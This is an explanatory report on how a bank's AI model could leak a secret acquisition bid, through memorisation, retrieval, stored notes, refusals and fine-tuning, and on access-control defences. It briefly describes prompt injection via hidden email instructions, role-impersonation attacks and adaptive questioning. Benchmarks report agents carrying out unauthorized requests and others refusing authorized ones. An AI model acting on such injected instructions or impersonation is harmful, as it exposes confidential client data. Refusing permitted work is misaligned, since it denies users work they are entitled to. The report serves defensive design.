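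Yan and colleagues think better training data is unlikely to explain the gap, partly because PIT, another family of dated models, performed steadily across its clean versions after 2014. PIT has 4 billion weights and showed a similar pattern, with 29.6 basis points in the clean test and 32.7 in the biased one. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no significant premium, but its signals predicted returns poorly in both tests. On the most cautious reading, later knowledge improved the predictions of the two stronger families by roughly a tenth to a sixth.

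### Trading agents before and after the cutoff

Larger effects appear in studies of agents that choose trades. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, using the companies in the Nasdaq-100 index. They compared six months of 2021, which the training data covered, with six months of 2024, after the training cutoff. The market rose by between 13 and 14 percent in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the second. With only one period on each side of the cutoff, luck and differences between individual shares could explain some of the drop.

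Li and colleagues then tested directly for memory by altering the information given to the agents. For ten large technology companies, at 30 important moments each between January 2022 and June 2023, they removed or rewrote events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and changed financial ratios. The agents left between 69 and 82 percent of their predictions unchanged, although an agent that relies on its inputs should often change its predictions when those inputs change.

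Remembered outcomes could explain why the agent ignored the altered facts, but so could a fixed expectation that large technology companies will rise. All the dates fell inside GPT-4o's training window, so the test has no baseline from a period the model could not remember.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) has a better design. Its researchers showed newer models each event with and without the company's name and dates, and separated events before each model's training cutoff from later ones. If the name helps only for events before the cutoff, the model is probably remembering the outcome. In the tests on trading before earnings announcements, the largest gain came from a model that could see the company's name and had probably seen the outcome in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction correctly for 59.2 percent of announcements before its cutoff, and trades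 on its answers earned 18.5 basis points each. After the cutoff, it was right 53.3 percent of the time and made no trades on any of 137 announcements. The pattern did not hold in tests on trading after bad news for agents that called the model four times. They gained as much from the name for events after the cutoff as for those before it, so something other than remembered outcomes must explain that gain.

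In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), economists at the San Francisco Fed, found a similar contrast outside the stock market. ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation for past periods matched standard benchmarks when it was told to imitate a forecaster of the time, but the forecasts they collected in real time were largely inaccurate and out of date.

### Why other studies find little bias

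*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, concluded that lookahead bias was modest when models predicted next-day share returns from news. The study used its own dated models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, to make predictions from Dow Jones newswire stories for 2008 to July 2023. It then simulated a portfolio that bought the tenth of shares with the highest predictions and bet against the lowest tenth. The clean ChronoBERT models achieved a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1, a much larger model whose training data covered the whole period, achieved 4.90, and the difference was not statistically significant. ChronoBERT models from later years also did about as well as earlier ones on the same news.

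Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers used the models. He and colleagues used them to turn each set of headlines into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, rather than to make forecasts. They then fitted a separate regression to link embeddings with returns in earlier months. That regression could use a remembered outcome only if the model encoded "this share rose the next day" in much the same way for every company. Embeddings can carry some memory, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed for inflation and unemployment, but a model can use its memory of a company more easily when it answers a question that names the company.

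The team's next paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), supports this explanation. The team prompted models directly to assess the news. The clean model's Sharpe ratio was 0.95, against 1.76 for the better of the ordinary models. The team infers that at least 54 percent of the predictive power remains without leakage. Lookahead bias accounts for at most the other 46 percent, because the ordinary models had also trained on far more text, which may have made them better at interpreting the news.

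Averaging also hides strong effects in a few companies. He and colleagues gave a small manufacturer the same weight as Apple in their portfolios, although models remember little about small manufacturers. In Gao and colleagues' headline data, the model put nearly all its probability on "unknown" for about 42 percent of cases, so the average bias could be small even if the bias in the remaining cases was substantial.

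Remembered facts can make forecasts worse as well as better. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports that, for headlines from GPT-3.5's training period, the model's ratings produced better trading results when the researchers removed company names. They concluded that general knowledge about a company had interfered with the model's ratings of the news, and that this hurt results more than lookahead helped them. A study that measures only profit could therefore find no net effect even if remembered facts had changed many forecasts, some for the better and some for the worse.

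Whether a model can use remembered facts also depends on what the prompt reveals. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, had GPT-4o judge whether economic data releases would strengthen a currency, without giving it the release dates. When asked to guess the year of each release, the model was right only 5.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o also gained no significant advantage over GPT-3.5 in the two years that only GPT-4o's training data covered. The returns from trading on its judgments were unrelated to those of a portfolio built from what the model could remember about currencies. Monthly growth figures look much the same in any decade, so they gave the model far fewer clues to a remembered outcome than a masked earnings call would.

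These studies suggest that remembered outcomes influence a forecast most when the model has seen them often, the prompt identifies the company and date, and the researcher uses the model's own answer. Some researchers try to remove this influence by subtracting the model's memory as it writes, as in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026). Others filter out forecasts that seem to depend on memorized text, and *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines the limits of this approach.

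### From public outcomes to a secret bid

The bank's assistant meets two of those conditions, because the trader names the target and reads the assistant's valuation directly. The uncertain condition is how well the model has learned the bid, which can't be determined from the number of copies alone.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the bank's situation, since it used fine-tuning. They trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on financial data about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from 2020 to 2022, and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52 to 72 percent in one model and from 55 to 77 percent in the other. On data they had not trained on, both models became about a fifth less accurate. Fine-tuning can therefore store facts that change a model's forecasts about those companies, and can make the model less accurate on other data.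 But the training data covered the test period and included many records for each company, whereas the bank's assistant would have to connect an offer price in a memo with a question about value.

These studies measure ratings, directions and returns, so none of them shows how far a valuation would move. In the headline data, full recall added about 0.16 percentage points to the next-day return for each step of the signal, or roughly 6,500 dollars on a purchase of 100,000 shares at 40 dollars. The example assumes that the assistant's valuation shifts from 42 to 49 dollars, a change of 17 percent, and no experiment on lookahead bias supports or excludes a shift of that size.

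There is better evidence that such an influence can go unnoticed. A model that rates a headline as good gives the same one-word answer whether it has reasoned from the news or remembered the price. The researchers needed thousands of forecasts, or a second model without the later data, to detect the difference, but a trader sees only one valuation. The bank's compliance staff cannot rely on a small average effect either, because remembered facts could leave the assistant's valuations of 1,500 companies unchanged but distort its valuation of the one the desk is about to buy.

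## How restricted documents reach a model through retrieval and stored notes

A model that never trained on the memo can still use it if a search system puts the memo into its context. The model can then quote the price of 52 dollars and the date of the announcement, so the trader may learn much more than they would from a slightly high valuation. But the bank has a better chance of preventing this than of finding a fact in the weights, because the memo is still a file with a list of authorized readers, and software can check that list before every answer.

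### From the shared drive to the trader's screen

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides retrieval into six stages, from the source documents to the delivery of the answer. A bank would add a log to these stages, and a restricted memo can reach a trader at any of them.

The system first builds an index. A program opens every file on the drive and splits the text into passages called chunks. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), chunks that are too large obscure the main point and chunks that are too small lose their meaning. The simplest way to let the program read everything is to give it an administrator's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar temptation for developers of agents, who grant broad credentials at the start because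 agents are most useful when they can do many things. An administrator's account can open the deal folder. This does no harm if the program tags every chunk of the memo with the memo's access control list, which names the people and groups who may open it. If the program copies only the text, the index contains the memo with no record of who may read it.

The access list can be wrong. A banker may save a restricted memo in a folder that is open to the whole firm, or label it "internal" instead of "confidential". An analyst who moved from the deal team to the trading desk in May might still belong to the deal team's access group in September. If the index updates its copy of the lists once a night, someone who lost access at noon can still find the memo that afternoon.

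Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, shows users only what they already have permission to view. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that these permissions are often much wider than the company intended because of public links, company-wide sites and old group memberships that no one has checked. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that designers of permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, but that agents don't get tired. A trader who would never have found a misfiled memo by browsing can now receive it in reply to an ordinary question.

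The system next turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in a database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people can recover approximate text from embeddings even if the database doesn't hold the original, so the database needs its own permissions. If a bank protects the deal folder but leaves the embeddings on an open server, anyone with access to that server can recover an approximate version of the memo.

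When the trader asks about the target, the system makes an embedding of the question and looks for chunks with similar embeddings. A second model may then reorder the results before the system picks the best few. The search selects for relevance, and the memo is highly relevant to a question about the target. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested retrieval without a permission check in a system that several customers shared, and 98 to 100 percent of the test queries leaked data from one customer to another.

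A permission check should remove the memo at this point, but it may check the wrong identity. If the assistant searches under its own account, the software checks the assistant's permissions rather than the user's, and the assistant is allowed to read the memo.

Software then assembles the prompt from the developer's instructions, the question, the remaining chunks and any saved material, such as an agent's notes. A check that covers only new search results misses the saved material. It also misses stored answers, which a system may reuse for common questions to save money. If a banker asks for the latest on the target at nine o'clock and the system saves a summary that mentions the bid, a trader who asks the same question at ten could receive that summary without any search.

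The log must include the memo's text for compliance staff to see what was in the context, so it is another copy that needs the same protection as the deal folder. If a bank adds its logs to the searchable archive, it indexes the memo a second time. Logs can also be inaccurate. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that a Copilot glitch allowed false audit logs and drew criticism in September 2025.

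### Checking permissions before or after the search

A database can exclude everything the trader may not read before ranking the rest, or it can rank everything, take the best results and then remove the forbidden ones. Suppose that seven of the ten best chunks for the trader's question come from the deal folder. If the database filters first, the model receives the ten best permitted chunks. If it filters afterwards, the model receives only three, and the seven forbidden chunks have already reached the software that builds the prompt, where a bug could pass them to the model.

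Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 studies in *Protection Is Not One Event* and concluded that late checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite an experiment in which a system that filtered results after the search exposed unauthorized text in 86.1 percent of queries. That figure appears to count text fetched before the filter ran, so it probably overstates how often users would see such text.

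The survey cites *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) in favour of early checks. The paper compared two designs using 50,000 documents belonging to 20 customers, stored in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In the first design, separate application code filtered the results after the search, and 2 of 1,000 queries leaked documents across customers. In the second, the database applied the permissions as part of the search, and no queries leaked documents.

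The experiment is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the kind of bugs that occur in application code, so the 0.2 percent depends on the bugs they chose and does not estimate how often real systems leak. Chance could easily produce the difference between two leaks and none, and a system with no leaks in 1,000 queries could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The better argument for the second design is that the database enforces the rule on every query, so a programmer who forgets a filter in one application can't expose the memo.

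Some databases hide records from certain users by searching all the data and then redacting the output. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that a determined user can infer hidden values from the side effects of the search.

Early checks also depend on accurate labels. In Liu and colleagues' tests, filtering before retrieval blocked restricted documents when the labels were complete. When 12.5 percent of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open, models again copied protected text word for word, at rates of 9.4 to 12.5 percent. The bank could treat unlabelled documents as closed, but then its employees would lose access to every harmless file without a label.

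Shen recommends the simpler precaution of running separate versions of the assistant for the public and private sides of a bank. If the traders' version has its own index and the memo never enters it, a mistake in the memo's access control list does not expose it to traders. But separate versions do not help if a banker saves the memo in a folder that the traders' index covers.

### Asking a model what is restricted

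When permissions are missing or unreliable, the bank could use a model to judge whether each question or document is restricted. Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, trained a small model to recognize confidential questions about car engineering. The model was meant to keep such questions from going to an outside AI provider, so the experiment did not test a barrier between departments.

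In the original paper, the filter caught 142 of 191 confidential questions, a recall of 74.35 percent. It caught 100 of the 101 questions that named a project, but only 42 of the 90 that did not, or 47 percent. Liu and colleagues report that recall dropped to 74 percent when questions omitted project names, but that figure covers both kinds of question. A human expert caught 76 percent of the same mixed set, so much of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves. Traders' questions would mostly omit project names. For example, "Which companies in this sector look cheap?" contains no code name, but the memo might be among the best matches.

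In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) had a model check both the question and the answer against the user's role. They wrote 389 questions about spells in the game Dungeons & Dragons, where wizards and clerics may use different spells. ARBITER reached 85 percent accuracy with the best of four small open models, while a plain filter that matched the user's role with tags on each document reached 91 percent. Based on the published rates, ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones. The plain filter let through about 5 forbidden questions. Some of its errors occurred because the model that wrote the answers already knew the game from its training, which a check on documents cannot prevent.

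Newer models do better in some tests, though not reliably. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested models on writing database queries for users who could see only certain rows. The violation rate was 50 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude's wrongful refusal rate was 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for DeepSeek-Coder.

*SudoBench* (2026) gave agents pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. Without information about who had authorized what, the two requests looked identical, and the models carried out both in 55 percent of pairs. Even with that information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32 percent of unauthorized requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more cautious but completed only 60 percent of authorized ones. The only reason given for some refusals was that the data was sensitive, for example because it came from the HR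 department.

Clear instructions can help a great deal. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), agents tended to open data before checking whether they were allowed to. When the researchers gave them an explicit checklist, every model passed at least 97 percent of the runs in which access depended on authorization. OpenAI's Astra had already passed 86 percent without the checklist. But the test had only 24 tasks and was so easy that it doesn't show how the models would handle a bank's more complicated rules.

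Once an agent opens the memo, the bid is in its context, even if the agent then decides that it shouldn't have opened it. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends that software outside the model check permissions before a query runs. A model's judgment could be more useful in an overnight scan of open folders for files that look like deal memos. The scan could lead to a misfiled memo being removed before anyone searched for it, and a compliance officer would need only a minute or two to dismiss a wrong guess.

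### Everyone in the conversation

Suppose a banker and a trader share a chat channel, and the banker asks the assistant there for news about the target. Because the banker is allowed to read the memo, a permission check on the banker lets the assistant use it in the answer, which the trader also reads.

*Position* proposes a stricter rule: the software should check the permissions of everyone involved before any document reaches the model. If D(u) is the set of documents that user u may open, the assistant may retrieve only from

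D(user 1) ∩ D(user 2) ∩ … ∩ D(user n),

the documents that all n participants may open. For an email, the participants include everyone copied in, and for a shared document, everyone who can read it. In the chat channel, the trader's presence excludes the memo.

If some participants lack permission to see a document, *Position* allows an assistant to ask for consent from the person who reviews its drafts. An assistant that sends messages without review must leave the document out. The bank cannot use the consent option for the memo, because a banker has no authority to share the bid with a trader. The control room would first have to bring the trader over the wall.

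The case for such a strict rule is that filters on questions and answers work only some of the time. An outsider could hide instructions in an email that lead the assistant to retrieve a secret and disguise it in a harmless-looking reply, which a human reviewer might approve. Liu and colleagues also tested a filter that removed copied wording from answers. It eliminated all copied passages of 20 tokens, but a simulated user who adapted each question to the previous answer still recovered 3 percent of the hidden facts from one model after one question and 48 percent within three. A one-question test would therefore have made the filter look far safer than it was.

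The rule makes the assistant less useful as more people join a channel. In a channel with 200 members from both sides of the bank, it might retrieve little beyond firm-wide announcements and public documents. The bank also has to consider later members, because a trader who joins the deal team's channel in October could scroll back to an answer the assistant gave in September, when every member was allowed to see it.

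### Notes shared across deals

An agent that has helped the deal team may save a note such as "client will pay up to 52" to avoid rereading the files. The note is a new document, with no access control list unless the software creates one. If agents on ten deals keep their notes in one store, a search for one deal can return a note about another. Michael and colleagues warned about this cross-deal contamination, which can happen even if the permissions on every original folder are correct.

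*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) extends permission rules to stored notes and to anything an agent derives from them. Each note has an audience, the list of people who may read it, and the software uses that list to decide whether the note may enter the context. If an agent combines a note that 40 bankers may read with one that 25 may read, and six people are on both lists, only those six should be able to read the result. In a test the paper cites, an audience rule kept every forbidden note out of the context in 79 invented scenarios. The comparison system had no such rule and was certain to include them, so the test shows that the rule works as designed but provides little evidence about notes assigned the wrong audience.

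An audience rule is also not enough when a banker works on two deals at once. She may read both sets of notes, but one client's confidential information should not shape her advice to the other. The software therefore has to record which deal each note belongs to and which deal the agent is working on.

Ordinary confidentiality labels do not make this distinction. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have automatically received the highest label among their sources. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested this with a fictional acquisition, and the resulting report was labeled "Highly Confidential". Inheriting the label prevents a summary from losing its classification, but files on two rival deals could both have that label. Kusenberg adds that a separate policy is needed to stop Copilot from processing the source material.

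The safest arrangement is for the bank to keep the agent's notes on each deal in a separate store and close that store when the deal ends. The agent then loses harmless lessons too, such as how long regulators took to approve a merger, unless someone reviews the notes and releases them.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

In early 2026 a control of this kind failed even though customers had configured it correctly. Companies can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep software such as Copilot from processing it. Copilot Chat still summarized labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft identified the fault on January 21 and attributed it to a code error that did not affect inboxes. Sent messages often quote the emails they answer,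 so Copilot could presumably read some incoming messages too.

The fault was still active in February. GMX reported that Microsoft later told the BBC it had deployed a fix to business customers worldwide. TechInformed points out that public copies of the incident record do not show when the defect first appeared, so its total duration is unknown. The copies also omit how many companies and emails it affected.

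Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* agrees that this is technically true but considers it beside the point, because the companies' policies barred the AI, not the user, from processing the emails.

At the bank, this fault would have let a banker get a summary of her own email about the bid, but it would not have shown that email to a trader. It is therefore not evidence of a leak between desks, and if Microsoft's account is correct, individual mailbox permissions worked. But a bank might give a shared assistant access to every folder and rely on labels alone to keep the memo out of its answers. A similar fault there could reveal the bid to every trader.

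To find the error, the bank would have had to test the assistant itself, for instance by storing an invented deal memo under the confidential label and regularly asking the assistant about it. A review of the bank's settings could not have revealed the error, since they were correct.

### What totals and refusals reveal

Permission checks usually test whether one reader may see one document, so they can miss what an answer reveals by combining many documents. In the scenario of the sales trader who asked about a stock, Shen identifies the mention of a pending acquisition as the breach. But the same reply also gives the average daily trading volume from all outside customers over the past 30 days, $34.56 million, which comes from their confidential orders even though no customer is named.

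Suppose the trader asks again after the next trading day and the average has risen to 36.56 million. The 30-day total has grown by

30 × (36.56 − 34.56) = 60 million dollars.

Customers therefore traded 60 million dollars more on the latest day than on the day that dropped out of the average. If only one customer trades this stock in such amounts, the trader knows that customer is active and can guess that more orders will follow. The trader doesn't know whether the customer is buying or selling, but the bank's records or the share price may suggest which. The bank could withhold totals that depend on only a few customers, or publish them once a month so nobody can compare one day with the next.

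Individually harmless documents can together expose the bid, as travel and billing records could in a training set. A patient employee could always have worked out the bid from an open calendar and a staffing list, but an assistant can do so in seconds, even for someone who only asked what was new at the company.

The bank could block such questions by checking whether the user may ask about a company, as *Beyond Document Retrieval* suggests. But a refusal also reveals information. Suppose the assistant covers 1,000 listed companies and the bank has secret deals involving 20 of them. The assistant always refuses to discuss those 20, and it wrongly refuses for 1 percent of the other 980, or about 10. For a trader who reads "I cannot discuss that company", the probability of a deal rises from 2 percent to 20 in 30, or about 67 percent. If the assistant wrongly refused for 10 percent of the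 others, the probability would be only 17 percent, but the assistant would be useless for 98 companies with no deal.

Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, describes an update that lets companies add their own compliance link to the error message shown when a policy blocks Copilot from using content. The link helps an employee who wants to know why Copilot won't summarize her file, but on a trading desk the message could confirm that the bank holds restricted information about the target company.

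*Beyond Document Retrieval* lists three possible responses when a user is allowed to see only part of what a question covers: reject the question, answer the permitted part and explain the omission, or ask the user to narrow the request. All three could alert a trader that something is being withheld. If the restricted document is a memo about a secret bid, the assistant should answer as it would if the memo did not exist. The system can make this possible by checking permissions before the search, so that the model receives a full set of permitted passages and has nothing to refuse. The trader may then buy the target's shares in good faith, and the bank has to rely on its watch list to catch the purchase. Once the deal is public and the target is on the restricted list, the assistant can refuse openly.

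## Who may use a model trained on restricted documents

Permission checks at retrieval work because each document is a separate file, which software can give to a banker and withhold from a trader. Fine-tuning removes that option because every user's answer depends on the same weights. The bank can still control who uses the model. *Position*, the Microsoft paper on access control, proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. The rule assumes that the developers started from a model trained on public data.

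If the training files contained one copy of the memo, no trader could therefore use the model, whether or not any test could recover the price. This rule is stricter than necessary if the model has learned nothing from the memo, but the bank no longer has to estimate how much the model learned from 45 exposures to it.

### Choosing documents and users together

Under this rule, hardly anyone could use a model that a bank fine-tuned on all its files. Everyone at the bank could use a model fine-tuned only on files open to the whole firm, but it would contain little information about the bank's specialist work.

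| | Style guide | Sector report | Deal memo | Financing plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bankers | May read | May read | May read | May read |
| Two analysts | May read | May read | No access | No access |
| One trader | May read | May read | No access | No access |

These permissions form a two-sided graph that links each employee to the documents they may read. A biclique is a set of employees and a set of documents in which every employee may read every document. The bank can safely fine-tune a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to the employees in that biclique.

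*Position* favors the biclique with the most links, counted by multiplying the number of employees by the number of documents. The two bankers and all four documents have 2 × 4 = 8 links, while all five employees and the two open documents have 5 × 2 = 10. The larger biclique therefore excludes the deal files. The bankers lose little, because they can use the shared model and retrieve the deal files when they need them.

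The number of links measures how useful a model might be, not how secret its documents are. If the deal had six documents instead of two, the software would choose the bankers' biclique by 16 links to 10, and the analysts and the trader would get no model. An administrator can avoid this by first naming the intended users, so that the software selects every document that all of them may read.

Finding the largest biclique takes a lot of computing in a big firm, so *Position* describes a shortcut. For each distinct access control list, the software collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the combination of people and documents with the most links. This works well where a few groups control access to most files, as in many companies. Microsoft offers a first version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its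 product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

The method fails if the access lists are wrong. Suppose a banker saves the deal memo in a folder that the whole firm can open. All five employees may now read three documents, which makes 5 × 3 = 15 links. The software follows its rule correctly by choosing that combination, but information about the bid then enters everyone's model. The software is biased towards this kind of mistake because a document gains links when its access list is too wide.

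Correcting the memo's label protects later retrieval searches, but it doesn't undo the changes the memo has already made to a fine-tuned model's weights. The bank should therefore search the selected documents for the names of companies in live deals before training starts. The control room would have to run that search, because an engineer with the list of names would learn which deals the bank was working on.

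Even accurate access lists leave two gaps that also occur in retrieval systems. Unrestricted records can together reveal a deal, and some bankers are allowed to read the files of two rival clients.

### Adapters switched on by permission

The bank could train a separate model for each desk. The traders' model would then contain nothing from the memo as long as the memo stayed out of its training files. But a bank with 20 live deals would have to train, store and update at least 20 more models for its deal teams.

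Adapters make this cheaper. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. In the most common type, LoRA, the adjusted weights are

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is a large table of original weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product is the adjustment. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, adds only 65,536. The bank can keep one copy of the original model and load the deal adapter only when someone on the deal team asks a question.

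In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one adapter for each of 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. For each question, software ranked the adapters by relevance and excluded those the user had no right to use. The researchers measured how well the model predicted the second half of a document from the first, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. When permissions excluded the right adapter, perplexity rose from 2.4 to 15.2 for Llama 2 and from 1.9 to 28.2 for Mistral.

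*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for why this kind of separation works. Each adapter trains only on its own group of documents, and an answer uses only the shared model and the adapters that match the user's permissions. A trader's answer therefore uses no weights that were changed by training on the memo. This is guaranteed as long as the labels are right, the system identifies the user correctly and nobody trained the shared model on restricted files.

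People with access to several groups of documents are harder to serve. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods:

- *Activate* switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their effects. Performance collapsed with more than two groups.
- *Merge* combines the adapters into one beforehand. It coped better with more groups but still got worse as the number grew.
- *Union* trains a new adapter on each combination of groups that some user may read. It worked best, but needs the most training.

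Jayaraman and colleagues compared the right adapter with a wrong one on general-knowledge questions, with two permitted groups. The right adapter's rate of exact answers was higher by 59 percentage points with Union, 20 with Activate and 18 with Merge. Twenty deals can be combined in more than a million ways, although a bank would need only the combinations that its employees have.

A better averaging method may not solve the problem of combining adapters. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary averaging with a method that averages the adapters' direction and size separately, and the results were almost the same. The test was weak, because the combined models answered only about 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the questions correctly, which left little room for a difference between the methods to show.

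The two teams interpret the same measurement in opposite ways. Both measure how reliably a membership inference test can tell which group's adapter is active, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jayaraman and colleagues scored 0.93 or more on four of five data sets with one permitted group, and take this as evidence that the switch works. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues got about 0.65 and conclude that their system cannot provide strict isolation, because the documents leave a detectable trace. A banker's adapter is supposed to carry traces of the deal, so the bank needs to know whether the trader's adapter does too. A high average score cannot show this, because one misfiled memo among thousands of documents in the traders' group would hardly change it.

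### What an unauthorized user gets instead

A system also needs a way to answer users who lack permission. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, which reads a secret key at the start of each prompt. A valid key turns on an adapter trained on the original documents. If the key is wrong or missing, LOCKET uses a "defended" adapter trained on the same documents, either after software has masked names and other personal details or with privacy noise added during training.

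The researchers tested the switch by putting each of 128,259 vocabulary tokens in the key's position, and only the key turned on the adapter with the original data. They then gave the models sentences from human-rights cases with a name missing and 50 names to choose from. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 53 percent of the time with the key and 7.5 percent without it, while random guessing would give 2 percent. Part of the 5.5-point difference between guessing and the score without the key may come from clues in the sentences rather than from training.

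Masking names would protect the bid poorly, because a memo without them can still teach a model that a bidder plans to pay a 30 percent premium for a mid-sized company in a particular industry. The bank should give traders an adapter trained only on documents they may read, or no adapter at all. In *Position*, the system uses a general-purpose public model without an adapter when an assistant writes to several people and no fine-tuned model is open to all of them.

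People can also share keys, as Virtu's employees allegedly did with the passwords to its database. Anyone who obtains a valid key gets the full adapter until the bank cancels the key. The bank could instead have its login system choose the adapter, so that no one has a key to pass on.

### Steering one model by the user's role

Another group of methods keeps the restricted information in a model that everyone uses and tries to control what the model reveals to each user. The simplest method is an instruction that lists what each role may know, but Jayaraman and colleagues tested access control by instruction and found it ineffective. Developers can also train the model to follow access rules. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, adds subtle signals about the user to each question and trains the model to give sensitive information only when those signals show that the user has permission.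 *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) makes the permission check part of the model's written reasoning.

Steering changes the model's internal activity while it answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first recorded this activity for questions from five departments, such as finance and legal, and calculated an average for each. When a user's question produces activity far from the average for that user's department, the software adds a correction:

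correction = α (own average − current activity) − β × sum of (other average − current activity)

The first part pulls the activity towards what is typical of the user's department, and the second pushes it away from departments whose information the user may not see. α and β set the strength of each part. If the activity is very far from the user's average, the system refuses to answer.

On a set of invented company questions, steering reduced the rate of forbidden terms from 2.5–4.7 percent to 0.5–0.9 percent. In another test, users pretended to hold a different role. They succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts without any rules, 28 to 31 percent when the prompt listed the rules, and 8 to 10 percent with steering. At a 10 percent success rate, a trader who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

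In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, found that permissions mostly affect a few directions in the model's activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation. They trained small corrections along such directions and reduced leakage to 0–2.5 percent in tests on medical-system records.

Steering is a useful extra layer that makes leaks less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. The tests also measure the wrong thing for a trading desk, because Zhang and colleagues counted forbidden terms in the answers. A valuation of 49 dollars contains no such terms, so a steered model could pass every test while the memo was still raising its valuations.

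### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can change the trained model, whoever uses it. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except for one document, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The privacy parameter ε sets the size of the permitted change, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails. Suppose that training without the memo has a 10 percent chance of producing a model that values the target above 48 dollars. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding the memo can raise that chance to at most 27 percent, because e¹ is about 2.7.

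The training software calculates each example's gradient separately and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total before it changes the weights. The size limit keeps any single example from changing the model much, and the noise hides much of the influence that remains. The model also learns less from documents the bankers may read, which makes it less useful to them.

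The guarantee covers one document at a time, and a deal produces many. To compare training on 20 deal documents with training on none, one has to remove them one by one, and each removal can change the probability by another factor of e^ε. For k documents the factor becomes

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With ε = 1 and 20 deal documents, the limit on how much the documents can raise an outcome's probability is a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. An outcome with a one in 485 million chance without the documents could become certain with them, so the limit gives no meaningful protection. The memo's 15 copies and near-copies alone would give a factor of about 3.3 million.

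The bank could restore the original bound by setting ε to 0.05 for each document, but this would require far more noise. *Position* concludes that protecting whole groups of documents in this way makes a model perform too poorly for real use. The bank could instead treat each deal as a single record and limit the combined effect of all the deal's documents. The model would then learn very little from any deal, and someone would have to label every email and draft with the deal it belongs to.

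A model with a loose bound may not leak in practice. Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained one defended adapter with ε of about 8, which permits a factor of roughly 3,000 even for one document. Their membership inference tests still did no better than chance against it, but scored about 0.63 against an adapter that relied on masking alone. However, the tests covered single records, not the combined effect of 20 documents about one deal.

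### When permissions change after training

Access lists keep changing after the bank has trained a model. *Position* notes that they can also be wrong, and leaves both problems for later work. A simple precaution that follows from its rule is for the bank to keep a record of every document it used and have software recalculate who may use the model whenever a list changes. If the bank discovers the mislabelled memo a week after training and corrects its list, the analysts and the trader immediately lose access to the model, while the two bankers keep it.

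The bank has to train a new model without the memo before the other three can use one again. This is more dependable than trying to delete the bid from the existing weights. Adapters greatly reduce the computation required. In experiments by Fleshman and colleagues, removing a document required retraining only the adapter that had used it, and that adapter was less than 0.1 percent the size of the original model.

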